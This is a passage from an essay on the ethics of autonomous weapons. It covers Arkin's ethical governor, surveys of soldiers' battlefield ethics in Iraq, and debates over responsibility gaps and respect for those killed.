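Arkin lists explanations that others have given for war crimes. Some of them, such as revenge for dead comrades and enjoyment of killing, would not apply to a robot. But the list also includes unclear orders, weak leadership and pressure from above for a high body count. These are institutional faults, and they would affect how an army programs its robots as well as how it commands its troops.

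### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory designed a component called an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between a robot's control software and its weapons, and blocks any lethal action that fails its checks. The US Army Research Office paid for the work.

The process starts when the control software proposes an attack. The governor turns the robot's sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is close to a hospital". It then retrieves the laws of war from a permanent store, which nobody can change without two-key permission, and the mission's rules of engagement from a temporary store.

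The governor checks the prohibitions first. If the attack would break even one, the governor suppresses it and tells the operator which rule was responsible. If the attack breaks none, the governor looks for a rule that requires it, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. Without such a rule, the weapon may not fire, even at a lawful target. If a target surrenders or is wounded, the robot is designed to treat him as a non-combatant and notify friendly forces to take him prisoner.

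An attack that passes both checks goes to a program that estimates the damage. The program tries different weapons and release points to find the combination that destroys the target with the least harm, then compares the result with a table of permitted damage for each of five levels of military necessity. The weapon may fire only when *F* = 0, *O* ≥ 1 and *D* ≤ *L*(*N*), where *F* is the number of prohibitions the attack would break, *O* is the number of rules that require it, *D* is the expected collateral damage and *L*(*N*) is the limit for a target of necessity *N*.

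The team built a prototype and tested it on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral. They were inside the permitted area, but the cemetery counted as a cultural site, so the governor blocked the attack. In a similar real case in 2006, an American drone filmed what the army took to be a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan, and the army said it held its fire because they were in a cemetery.

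In another scenario, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500 lb bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill whoever was in the taxi. It allowed the attack because the table permitted low collateral damage for a target of that importance.

These demonstrations show that a computer can apply such rules once it has the facts, but not that it can find the facts itself. The simulation supplied the enemy soldiers already identified, and the designers acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption. The designers' table of permitted damage was hypothetical, and like the radar munition's fixed limit, it can become wrong when the plan changes. The governor searches for the least harmful way to destroy the convoy, but it does not check whether the army could stop the convoy without destroying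 it.

The army seems to have done little with the design, and no army is publicly known to have fitted it to a weapon. Hyman, a technology writer, asked Arkin whether the Department of Defense meant to use it. Arkin said that he had handed in the project and received "little or no feedback", although the department kept talking to him. In an interview with Robohub, he described adapting the governor for health-care robots.

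In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, the ethicist Jai Galliott makes the more modest suggestion of using AI only to prevent attacks on protected symbols, protected sites and people signalling surrender. Such a system would not have to judge who is a lawful target. An army could also fit it to a weapon that a person fires, and so have much of the benefit of Arkin's governor without giving up human control.

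### What American troops reported in Iraq

Arkin's evidence about human soldiers comes largely from an anonymous survey of American troops in Iraq, the fourth by the army's Mental Health Advisory Team (2006). According to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*, the team questioned soldiers and Marines in August and September 2006 and asked about battlefield ethics for the first time.

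Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Seventeen percent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life or get important information about insurgents. About 10 percent said they had mistreated non-combatants by unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Those with high levels of anger or heavy combat experience were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

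The army repeated the questions in 2007 and then tried to improve soldiers' answers through training. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) describes a course of 60 to 90 minutes in which officers and sergeants showed their own subordinates clips from war films such as *Platoon* and discussed the clips with them. The researchers surveyed one brigade before the course and again about three months afterwards. The table shows the percentage of soldiers who gave each answer.

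| | Iraq, 2006 | Iraq, 2007 | Brigade before training | Brigade after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 37 | 34 | 30 | 21 |
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13 | 14 | 14 | 5 |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36 | 34 | 36 | 59 |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44 | 41 | 42 | 64 |

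The published figures for 2006 differ. In Arkin's list, 45 percent of soldiers did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. That leaves 55 percent who would, but the table gives 44 percent. By either figure, many soldiers would not have reported a serious crime.

U.S. Army Medical Command's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008), which reports the 2007 survey, warns that nobody had validated the ethics scales and that attitudes are only weakly linked to behaviour. A soldier who says that all civilians should be treated as insurgents may still treat them decently. Others may have hidden what they had done, even though the survey was anonymous.

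A bigger problem for Arkin is that the survey did not ask soldiers whether they had unlawfully killed anyone. They admitted to misconduct at close quarters, in house searches and at checkpoints, which is work that loitering munitions do not do. The survey is good evidence that stress and anger make soldiers behave worse, but it gives no rate of wrongful killing to compare with a machine's.

The training results also suggest that people can do better. Reports of needless damage to property fell by nearly two thirds after a course that took less than two hours, although Arkin calls it unrealistic to expect normal human beings to obey the laws of war amid the horror of battle, even when trained. Warner and colleagues could not assign soldiers to the course at random, so something else may have caused part of the change, and the fall in hitting and kicking was small enough to be due to chance.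 Still, compared with waiting for a better robot, training the soldiers an army already has is cheaper and can be done now.

### Real soldiers and imagined machines

Arkin's central comparison is lopsided because it sets real soldiers, including the angriest and most exhausted, against a machine that works as its designers hope it will. In *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks*, Bain (2026) reports a recent version of this hope, that a weapon might one day work out its own ethics and so escape human bias. Bain adds that no existing weapon can do this.

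Arkin can reply that any argument for developing a new technology must refer to something that does not exist yet, and that he has listed the problems still to be solved. That is a fair defence of his research, but it does not help an army decide what to use today.

The comparison also omits a third option, the remotely piloted drone. Its crew are as safe as any robot's owners, so the advantage of not needing to shoot first comes from taking people off the battlefield, not from autonomy.

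But distance from danger does not guarantee restraint either. In February 2010 an American helicopter attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, after a drone crew in Nevada had watched them for hours. As many as 23 civilians died. American investigators found that the crew had played down signs of children in the vehicles. The crew were in no danger themselves, but they believed that the convoy threatened American special forces nearby. Arkin rightly cites the case as evidence of human failings. It also shows that people may shoot too readily to protect comrades, and an army could easily program the same priority into a machine.

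### The claim that armies must use such weapons

Sending a soldier seems wrong if a machine would do the job as well and spare the soldier's life. Bradley Strawser developed this idea into a principle of unnecessary risk in *Moral Predators* (2010), a paper on remotely piloted aircraft. Under this principle, someone who orders another person to pursue a good goal must not expose that person to a potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means would not. The duty applies only if other things are equal and the safer means would not violate justice or make the world worse. Strawser compares the drone to a robot that defuses bombs. An officer who had such a robot available but sent a person instead would need a very good reason.

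The principle gives much less support to autonomous weapons than to piloted drones. A pilot in Nevada is already out of danger, so making her aircraft autonomous does not make her safer. The principle applies to autonomy only where remote control fails, for instance because the enemy jams the link, and the alternative is to send people. Attacks on air defences are the best example. Air forces have long sent pilots to attack the radars that guide missiles at them, and a munition that finds and attacks a radar on its own spares pilots that risk.

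Erich Riesen extends the argument in *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022). He points out that drones protect their crews from death but not from psychological harm or the moral injury of having killed. Autonomous weapons could protect soldiers from these harms too, which gives an army fighting a just war a strong reason to use them. He also argues that there is a duty to develop them, because machines that don't need to defend themselves could fight with non-lethal weapons, sparing enemy soldiers as well as civilians. Both claims concern weapons that reliably comply with the laws of war, and Riesen thinks other considerations could outweigh both the reason and the duty.

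Riesen's second claim fits the principle of minimal force better than any other argument in this debate, but armies show little sign of acting on it, since the autonomous munitions in use carry explosives. His first claim raises a concern, because distress at killing is one of the things that make soldiers hesitate, and an army that removes it may find killing easier to order.

A duty to protect soldiers also cannot justify moving the danger onto civilians. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) judge all autonomous weapons by whether they redistribute risk fairly, and argue that some would pass. Strawser's own conditions about justice would rule out a munition that saves the lives of two pilots but is expected to kill three more villagers than the pilots would have.

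The general form of the argument still appeals to people who regret that such weapons exist. In *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI*, Albert (2026) defends what he calls the path of less harm, arguing that democracies should keep developing military AI but with much stronger safeguards. Whether this reasoning supports autonomous weapons depends on whether they actually cause less harm.

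### Atrocities without anger

In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz dispute the assumption that killing is better when it is done without emotion. They argue from the history of systematic killing that detachment produces atrocities of its own. When killing becomes a process, the people who run it come to value the lives they take less and lose the habit of judging what they are doing. In their view, autonomous weapons repeat both effects and sometimes make them worse.

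Plenty of historical evidence supports them. The officials who drew up transport lists for the Nazi death camps did not need to be angry or afraid. In 1968, by contrast, Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between American troops and Vietnamese villagers during the massacre at My Lai because he was horrified by what he saw. A machine without emotions would have neither the rage of the men who were shooting nor Thompson's horror. Arkin's group experimented with a substitute, a "guilt" value that rises when a robot causes more harm than it estimated and progressively disables its weapons. A massacre that caused only the estimated harm would not raise this value.

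Whoever owns an autonomous weapon also loads its rules. This weakens an argument that a defender of Arkin might make, that the camps were evil because of what their organisers wanted and that a governor loaded with the laws of war would have blocked every order. The Russian drone that attacked the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia apparently did what its makers had trained it to do. Autonomous weapons also reduce the number of people whose cooperation a government needs to kill civilians, and so the number who may refuse or tell others.

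It is less clear how much protection refusal gives. Refusals like Thompson's are rare, and most soldiers in the 2006 survey would not even have reported a comrade for mistreating a civilian. Renic and Schwarz's argument is most convincing for weapons that work through long lists of people, because the routine they describe can develop there. It hardly applies to a battery commander who launches one munition at one radar.

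### The freedom not to shoot

Soldiers sometimes spare enemies they have a right to kill. Walzer collects several such cases. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, did not fire at a man who ran along a parapet holding up his trousers. Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer in the First World War, had an Austrian officer in his sights when the man lit a cigarette, and Lussu found he could not shoot. He offered the shot to his corporal, who also refused. The poet Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath and did not want to kill a naked man, so he passed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German.

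None of these enemies had surrendered, and neither the law nor Walzer says that killing them would have been a crime. The soldiers saw a fellow human being in the man they were aiming at. Alex Leveringhaus, in *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), thinks it is valuable that a person who is about to kill can always do otherwise, out of pity or for no reason he could explain. A machine that has matched a target to its instructions will attack, so replacing the soldier would remove the possibility of mercy even if the machine made fewer mistakes.

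Arkin himself cites evidence that might make restraint among soldiers look common. S. L. A. Marshall, an American army historian, claimed that only about 15 percent of infantrymen in the Second World War fired at the enemy in an engagement, although 80 percent had the chance. Arkin takes such figures to show a lack of "offensive spirit", but the men could equally have chosen not to kill. Later historians have found little sign that Marshall collected the data to support his number, so neither side should rely on it.

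The obvious reply to Leveringhaus is that a soldier who is free to spare a lawful target is also free to murder a prisoner. Civilians might gladly give up the first possibility to be rid of the second. The case of Graves's German also shows how unreliable mercy is, since his life depended on who held the rifle. Leveringhaus could answer that the choice has value apart from its results. But that value would have to be very high to outweigh many lives that a more accurate machine would save.

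His argument is also strongest for weapons that people aim at someone they can see. Soldiers who fire artillery at a map reference cannot notice that a man is smoking. Replacing their shells with autonomous munitions therefore removes very little opportunity for mercy, much less than replacing a sniper does.

### Evidence that would settle the comparison

Arkin's claim is empirical, and an army could test it by giving the same missions and information to infantry, remote pilots and autonomous weapons, in conditions where the testers know who everyone is. Some of the people in the test area would be surrendering, wounded or disguised, and some of the orders would be unlawful. The testers would count each group's wrongful attacks and its opportunities to make them, because a group might make few wrongful attacks only because it had few opportunities. They would also need to count successful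 missions, because a machine could avoid wrongful attacks by never firing.

Such a test would have to be large. If people wrongly attacked someone in one decision out of 1,000, and a machine in one out of 2,000, testers would need about 47,000 decisions from each to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. Simulations can produce that many decisions for a machine, but collecting them from soldiers would be slow and expensive, and soldiers in an exercise know that nobody will die. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that unreliability affects how, when and where armies may use these weapons and does not support a blanket verdict on them, so the test would also have to cover each setting separately.

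No army appears to have published a comparison like this, though armies that test autonomous weapons may well hold some of the data. To claim a duty to use these weapons against people, they would have to publish that data, including the results for the soldiers and remote pilots the weapons would replace.

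## Responsibility for a wrongful killing

Even an autonomous weapon that outperformed soldiers would sometimes kill the wrong people. When a soldier does so, investigators know whom to question first. Some philosophers argue that when an autonomous weapon does so, there may be nobody who deserves the blame, and that this alone makes the weapon wrong to use, however rarely it errs.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper on machines that learn and so behave in ways their makers cannot predict. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) contains the best-known version of the argument as applied to war.

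### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not malfunctioned. It knows that the soldiers want to surrender and has a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when the pilot is a machine.

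1. Armies may use only those means of fighting that leave someone responsible for the deaths.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does, unless they were negligent.
3. The commander is not responsible for it either, because the weapon chose the target.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. Such a weapon therefore leaves nobody responsible, and using it is unjust.

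Sparrow thinks that we owe even our enemies someone who will answer for their deaths, and that without this we treat them like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they were killed. Enforcing the rules of war also requires identifying the people who broke them. He accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidental deaths. His condition excludes only weapons that typically cause deaths for which nobody is responsible, and he suggests that anti-personnel mines are among them, because the people who lay them do not decide who will die.

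If the programmers warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway. Sparrow thinks that if the weapon also learns from experience, blaming its programmers is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

An artillery officer is responsible for a shell that lands off target because he accepted that risk when he fired. Sparrow agrees that the same is true of a commander who uses a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, Sparrow argues, the commander's orders influence its actions without determining them, and the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the commander.

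We could punish the machine only if it could suffer, and in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, and sending it to be destroyed would be morally no better than sending a soldier to die. Sparrow compares the weapons he has in mind to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to be held responsible for what they do.

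### A munition that strikes a bus

Suppose a commander sends the radar-hunting munition over its square for an hour. An enemy radar switches on, its signal bounces off a passing bus, and the munition follows the reflection and kills 12 passengers.

Sparrow's argument does not cover this weapon, which only matched a signal to a library. He says that "fire and forget" systems raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons, so on his account the commander is responsible for the strike on the bus as a gunner is responsible for a stray shell.

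It may still be hard to find anyone who did wrong. If the manufacturer knew that reflections could fool the munition and hid this, the manufacturer is to blame. If the commander's staff told him that buses used the road every ten minutes and he launched anyway, he is to blame. But suppose the manufacturer tested the munition thoroughly and told the army that about one launch in 10,000 would hit the wrong object. The army closed the road, and the commander checked that it was closed, but the bus driver had not heard about the closure and took the road as usual. Twelve people died even though everyone in the army and the factory took reasonable care. Any reply to Sparrow has to deal with this version of the case.

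### Whether the machine's choice clears the commander

Some critics deny that the machine makes a choice that could relieve people of responsibility for the killing. Michael Robillard, in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017), concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly argues that artificial intelligence continues a long history of weapons that put distance between soldiers and the people they harm, and that it does not alter the moral structure of war. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, by contrast, takes seriously the idea of holding robots responsible, though the idea does not plausibly apply to a loitering munition.

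Simpson and Müller think that Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers counts against him. When children kill for the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group that abducts and arms them, its leader Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants are plainly responsible. Kony wanted the killings, but people can also be responsible for harm that nobody wanted. Someone who lets a learner drive a car alone is negligent, even if the learner is partly competent. Likewise, an army that released a machine capable of murdering prisoners would be to blame for releasing it, and having no idea what the machine could do would make the decision worse. I find no good answer to this argument in Sparrow's paper, and it defeats his most dramatic case.

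Responsibility can also fall on several people. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, points out that a military hierarchy already divides responsibility between levels and limits what each level may do. If an army uses autonomous weapons within that system, the weapons' creators and the civilian and military superiors share responsibility for what the weapons do. In the case of the bus, engineers decided how closely a signal had to match, a ministry accepted the failure rate, a general allowed launches near roads, and the commander chose the square and the hour. Investigators could trace the strike to a mistake by any of them.

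Sharing responsibility among the people involved works well when somebody made a mistake, but if all of them took reasonable care, there is no blame to divide. It is also risky when several people were slightly careless, since each can say that their own part was too small to matter.

### What the commander controls

*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich 2019) defends the commander's responsibility while accepting Sparrow's claim that responsibility requires control. On Himmelreich's strict definition, a commander controls an outcome if he can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if he gave it and would not occur if he did not.

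By this test the commander does not control the strike on the bus, because in most similar situations the same order would have led the munition to a radar or to nothing. But he does control a broader outcome, that the munition is in the air and may or may not hit a target. Himmelreich calls the first a particular outcome and the second a probabilistic outcome, and argues that control over the second is enough.

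Himmelreich illustrates this with a killer who has two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. Nobody would excuse the killer just because he does not control which captive dies. Unlike the killer, the commander means no harm to civilians, so Himmelreich adds a second example, in which a mountain rescue leader sends rangers to save an injured climber. Everyone knows the risk, and the climber and a ranger both die. The leader may not be blameworthy, but he is answerable, meaning that others may require him to explain why he took the risk and perhaps to apologise.

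Himmelreich's distinction between being answerable and being blameworthy addresses much of Sparrow's concern. The relatives of the passengers can learn who launched the munition and why, even if he did nothing wrong. But the commander controls the broader outcome only in the sense that he decides whether to launch, because that outcome includes the munition hitting nothing. Himmelreich also leaves open when a commander is to blame as well as answerable, and how improbable a result can be and still count as part of the risk he took. If the chance was one in 10,000, the commander may have little to explain beyond why the launch was worthwhile and what he did about the road.

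### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for the bus, but deny that this makes the weapon unjust. Their argument starts from bridge engineering. A bridge has to reach a required degree of reliability, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level, but it does not have to survive everything. A lorry driver who ignores the weight limit is responsible if the bridge collapses as a result, and so is a builder who put too much sand in the concrete. But if the heaviest rain in 300 years destroys a sound bridge, nobody is to blame for the deaths, because making it strong enough to survive would have used money that could do more good elsewhere.

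A public authority would have to set the required reliability for autonomous weapons and license each type. Engineers would have to build to that standard, and commanders would have to stay within the conditions it assumes. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. But if the standard rightly allowed a weapon to attack, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, nobody would be to blame for that civilian's death. Somebody might still owe compensation, as a drug company might to the rare patient who hallucinates because of a useful malaria drug.

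Simpson and Müller set two conditions on the standard. The weapon must expose enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and the remaining risk must be as low as technology allows. They compare these civilians to villagers living below a new dam. The dam might burst, but the villagers are better off if it is less likely to drown them than the floods it prevents would have been.

People accept this reasoning about bridges and medicines, and there is no obvious reason why someone must always be to blame for a mechanical failure in war if that isn't so in peacetime. The comparison with the dam is weaker because it assumes that the army would otherwise have sent people to do the same job. If the army would have left the radar alone because the attack was too dangerous for its pilots, the munition exposes the passengers to a risk they would not have faced at all.

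Outsiders cannot tell from a single strike on a bus whether a munition meets its standard, just as they cannot tell from one hallucinating patient whether a drug does. They would need to know how many launches and mistakes there were, and armies seldom publish those figures. Without them, an army could excuse any mistake as one of the failures the munition's standard allows.

The number of launches also affects who bears the most responsibility for a wrongful killing. A failure rate of one in 10,000 looks negligible to an officer launching one munition. But a ministry that expects its forces to launch 20,000 should expect two mistaken killings, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent. The officials who approve the failure rate may be far from the attack, but they can be much surer than the officer that somebody will die this way.

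### Accepting responsibility in advance

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that people could close the gap by knowingly accepting responsibility. They object to blaming a general just because of his rank, since he may have neither intended nor foreseen what the weapon did. But a designer or commander can make what they call a moral gambit. He goes ahead knowing the weapon may do something nobody predicted, hopes it will not, and accepts beforehand that he will be responsible if it does. He must do this freely, so no superior can order him to. They think such a gambit is permissible for non-lethal autonomous weapons but not for lethal ones.

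Their proposal gives the relatives someone to turn to. But accepting responsibility cannot make a careful person guilty. A man who promises to take the blame for whatever his brother does may have to pay his brother's debts, but he does not become a thief when his brother steals. Similarly, the commander can take on only duties in advance, such as explaining the strike, making amends or resigning. An officer in wartime may also have little freedom to refuse, and those readiest to accept may have thought least about the risk.

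### Criminal liability

The dispute so far has been about moral blame, which is distinct from criminal liability and state responsibility. Criminal liability allows a court to punish an individual, and prosecutors must usually prove what that person intended or knew. State responsibility requires a state to answer for its breaches of international law, usually by paying compensation. An officer can deserve blame without having committed a crime, and a state can owe compensation when no individual is guilty.

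The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Under Article 30, a person intends a result if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A commander might launch a munition for a trivial gain, knowing that it has a one in 20 chance of hitting a crowded bus. He isn't aiming at the passengers, and he doesn't know that they will die. He is reckless, and Marta Bo, a scholar of international criminal law, explained in 2021 how a requirement of intention may leave such conduct unpunished. The statute's separate crime of causing excessive civilian harm requires the attacker to know that the attack will cause such harm, so it may not cover him either.

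The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a stricter view in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. It held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The International Criminal Court applies its own statute and does not have to follow that ruling.

The same difficulty arises when people fire the weapons. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for a building held by the Taliban, and killed 42 people. The American military disciplined 16 of its members but prosecuted none, saying that the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts. Autonomous weapons would probably make such cases more common, because the people who use them more often decide what risks to accept than whom to kill.

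Criminal law can assign responsibility when someone intends the harm. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, published by the technology ethics institute IEET, points out that the law has long dealt with people who direct others to commit crimes. An adult who sends an unsuspecting child to deliver poison is the murderer, even though the child hands it over. A commander who deliberately sends an autonomous weapon against civilians is at least as clearly guilty, but this rule does not cover a commander who is only reckless.

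Command responsibility is of limited help in assigning liability for wrongful killings by autonomous weapons. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if forces under his effective control commit crimes because he failed to control them properly. He must either have known about the crimes or have been in circumstances where he should have known, and he must have failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or have them investigated. The doctrine is attractive here because "should have known" covers some carelessness, but it requires a crime by someone else, and a munition has no intentions and so cannot commit one. The doctrine therefore does not cover a lieutenant whose own munition hits a bus, though it would cover a colonel who ignored his lieutenants' deliberate attacks on villages.

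National law can reach further, since many countries' military courts can try an officer for negligent killing or neglect of duty. A reckless commander could therefore still be held liable, but only if the government is willing to prosecute its own officers.

### What the state owes

Rinaudo (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Victims’ Rights*, warns that if nobody can identify a responsible person, victims may also find it harder to obtain a remedy. State responsibility can partly protect them. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. It cannot avoid responsibility by saying that the munition chose the target, because its own officer launched the munition.

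A state is legally required to pay compensation only if it has violated international law, and lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake counts as a violation. States sometimes pay without settling the point. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the *Vincennes* shot down their airliner, without admitting legal liability. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in 2016 that states should be liable for "war torts", serious violations of humanitarian law that need not involve a crime by any individual. A state could go further and agree to pay for every civilian its autonomous weapons kill by mistake. It would also owe the families an investigation so that they could learn why their relatives died.

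### Answering for a death and approving a strike

Sparrow's argument is strongest against weapons whose behaviour nobody can estimate. If no one knows how often or in what conditions such a weapon goes wrong, an authority cannot set a sensible standard for it and a commander cannot know what risk he is accepting. Armies should not use these weapons because the people who released one would be to blame for doing so, a slightly different reason from Sparrow's.

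When a weapon has a known failure rate and firm limits, however, a named officer can decide whether the risk of each launch is justified, and the army can keep records that let investigators reconstruct what happened. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) suggests that people write down in advance what an autonomous system may do, in an "advance control directive" modelled on the documents in which patients decide about future medical treatment. Investigators could then compare the strike with the directive. Devitt leaves open whether such systems will be predictable enough for this to work, and a directive that failed to anticipate reflected radar signals would not have saved the passengers.

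None of this requires a person to approve each dive. Sparrow expects a rule requiring human approval to solve the problem only for a while, because fast combat and vulnerable radio links will push armies to abandon it. He also doubts that approval always settles who is responsible. A fighter pilot who shoots because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile is relying on a judgement he did not make, and an army could blame him for an error he could not have caught.

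A commander who launches the munition knowing its failure rate, the area and the people likely to be there can be responsible for the deaths of the bus passengers without having seen the bus. To show that someone must also approve the strike itself, critics need to explain what the passengers were owed before they died, besides having someone held responsible afterwards.

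## Respect for the person who is killed

The families of the bus passengers may receive an explanation, compensation and an apology, but only after the deaths. Several philosophers think an army also owes something to the people it kills at the moment it kills them, and that a machine cannot provide it. If they are right, an army could wrong people by killing them with an autonomous weapon even if the weapon made no mistake. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) follows the ICRC in separating such objections from those that better technology could answer.

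Most of these arguments concern enemy soldiers, although an army may lawfully kill them. A civilian killed by mistake has an obvious complaint, but a soldier killed lawfully has one only if the attacker chose or killed him in a wrongful way.

### Hostility towards a person

In *War and Massacre*, written during the Vietnam War, Thomas Nagel (1972) tries to explain why some acts in war would be wrong even if they saved more lives than they took. He starts from the idea that fighting is a relation between people, and that hostile treatment of a person must be justified by something about that person. An attack must be "aimed at him as a subject", meaning it should express an attitude towards him and he should be able to recognise himself as its object.

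Nagel admits it sounds odd, but he holds that firing a machine gun at a man who is throwing grenades treats him as a human being, because the shots are directed at the danger he poses. The gunner might also stop him by shooting his wife and children, who are standing nearby, and capturing him in the confusion. That would use the family to stop him, though nothing about them warrants an attack.

As a rough test, Nagel asks what the attacker could say to the victim to justify the attack. A soldier with a bayonet could say, "It's either you or me." Nobody could expect the people of Hiroshima to accept the justification that they had to burn to give their government a reason to surrender.

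The same idea limits what soldiers may do to each other. An enemy soldier is a target because he is armed and fighting, so an attack should do no more than stop him. Weapons designed to disfigure or torture "attack the men, not the soldiers", so Nagel condemns napalm and flamethrowers whoever the target is.

Nagel's principle does not require an attacker to see the victim or know his name. Saving lives is not enough to justify breaking it. Nagel accepts that keeping the principle may be unbearable in an extreme case, but he thinks that someone who then breaks it still acts without justification. So if autonomous weapons violate the principle, a good safety record does not justify using them.

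### A death that nobody decides on

*Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) applies Nagel's principle to autonomous weapons. Sparrow accepts that such weapons may one day obey the rule of distinction, at least against ships, tanks and aircraft in a limited area, and might even do so better than people. But he objects that killing in war is compatible with respect only if the killer stands in Nagel's relation to the victim and recognises what makes him a combatant. When an autonomous weapon picks a target, no person is considering that target, and the weapon cannot consider him as a person would. Sparrow writes that, in a fundamental sense, nobody decides whether the target should live or die.

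The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* argues that if it is wrong to treat people as mere means, it seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat them.

Sparrow raises the main objection to his own argument. He treats the weapon as the killer, but a weapon that is not a moral agent may be only the instrument with which an officer kills. The relation that matters would then be between the officer, who does intend to kill, and the people the weapon strikes.

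### Artillery, missiles and mines

The officer who launches an autonomous weapon does not know whom it will kill, but this is common in war. Sparrow gives the example of an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away and is unlikely to know who is there. One possible difference is that particular people are at those coordinates, whether or not the officer knows who they are, while it may still be undetermined whom an autonomous munition will strike. But it is equally undetermined whom a mine will kill. The distinction between missiles and autonomous weapons is also unclear, since some cruise missiles already choose from a list of targets, as Sparrow said in an interview with Ethics & International Affairs (2016).

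Jenkins and Purves (2016) reply to Sparrow in a paper also called *Robots and Respect*. They conclude that the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones does not exist. Dombrovszki likewise accuses most critics of autonomous weapons of a double standard.

A critic could avoid this charge by condemning the older weapons too. That is easy for anti-personnel mines, which most states have renounced, and Sparrow notes that the comparison may make people more uneasy about mines without making them accept robots. Condemning artillery is much harder. By most estimates, shells caused more than half of the battle casualties of the First World War. A principle that forbids gunners to fire at people they cannot see would rule out nearly all modern war, and a country under invasion could hardly defend itself while following it.

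It is more useful to ask what the person using a weapon decides and what reason he could give the person it kills. The table applies Nagel's test to six weapons.

| Weapon | What is still open when someone uses it | Reason its user could give the person killed |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Nothing except whether the shot hits | "You were about to shoot" |
| Artillery fired at a trench | Which of the soldiers there will die | "You were holding that trench" |
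| Cruise missile fired at a headquarters | Who will be inside | "You were helping to run the war from there" |
| Anti-personnel mine | Who will tread on it, when, and whether anyone will | "You walked here" |
| Munition that hunts radars | Which radar it will hit, if any | "You were operating a radar against our aircraft" |
| Munition that hunts armed people | Whom it will hit, and whether he is a fighter | "You were carrying a weapon" |

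An attack can satisfy Nagel's principle without anyone choosing a particular person to kill. Only the rifleman makes that choice, so every other weapon in the table would fail if respect required it. The soldiers in the trench and the radar crew are killed for something they are doing in the war, and the officer has that reason in mind when he orders the attack. The mine is harder to justify under the principle because it kills people for walking somewhere, which is not a reason to kill anyone. A fenced minefield that only an attacking army would try to cross is easier to justify. Carrying a weapon is a good reason for killing someone in a trench line but often a poor one in a village.

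The gunner still differs from the commander of an autonomous munition in one way. Before the gunner fires, an observer or analyst has usually concluded that there are enemy soldiers in the trench. The commander has concluded only that there may be radars in the square, and leaves the munition to identify them, so no person has judged that the victim of this strike is a lawful target. Recognising a radar pulse is so mechanical that it is hard to see how having a person do it would show the radar's crew more respect, but recognising a fighter can take far more judgement.

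### Disrespect by convention

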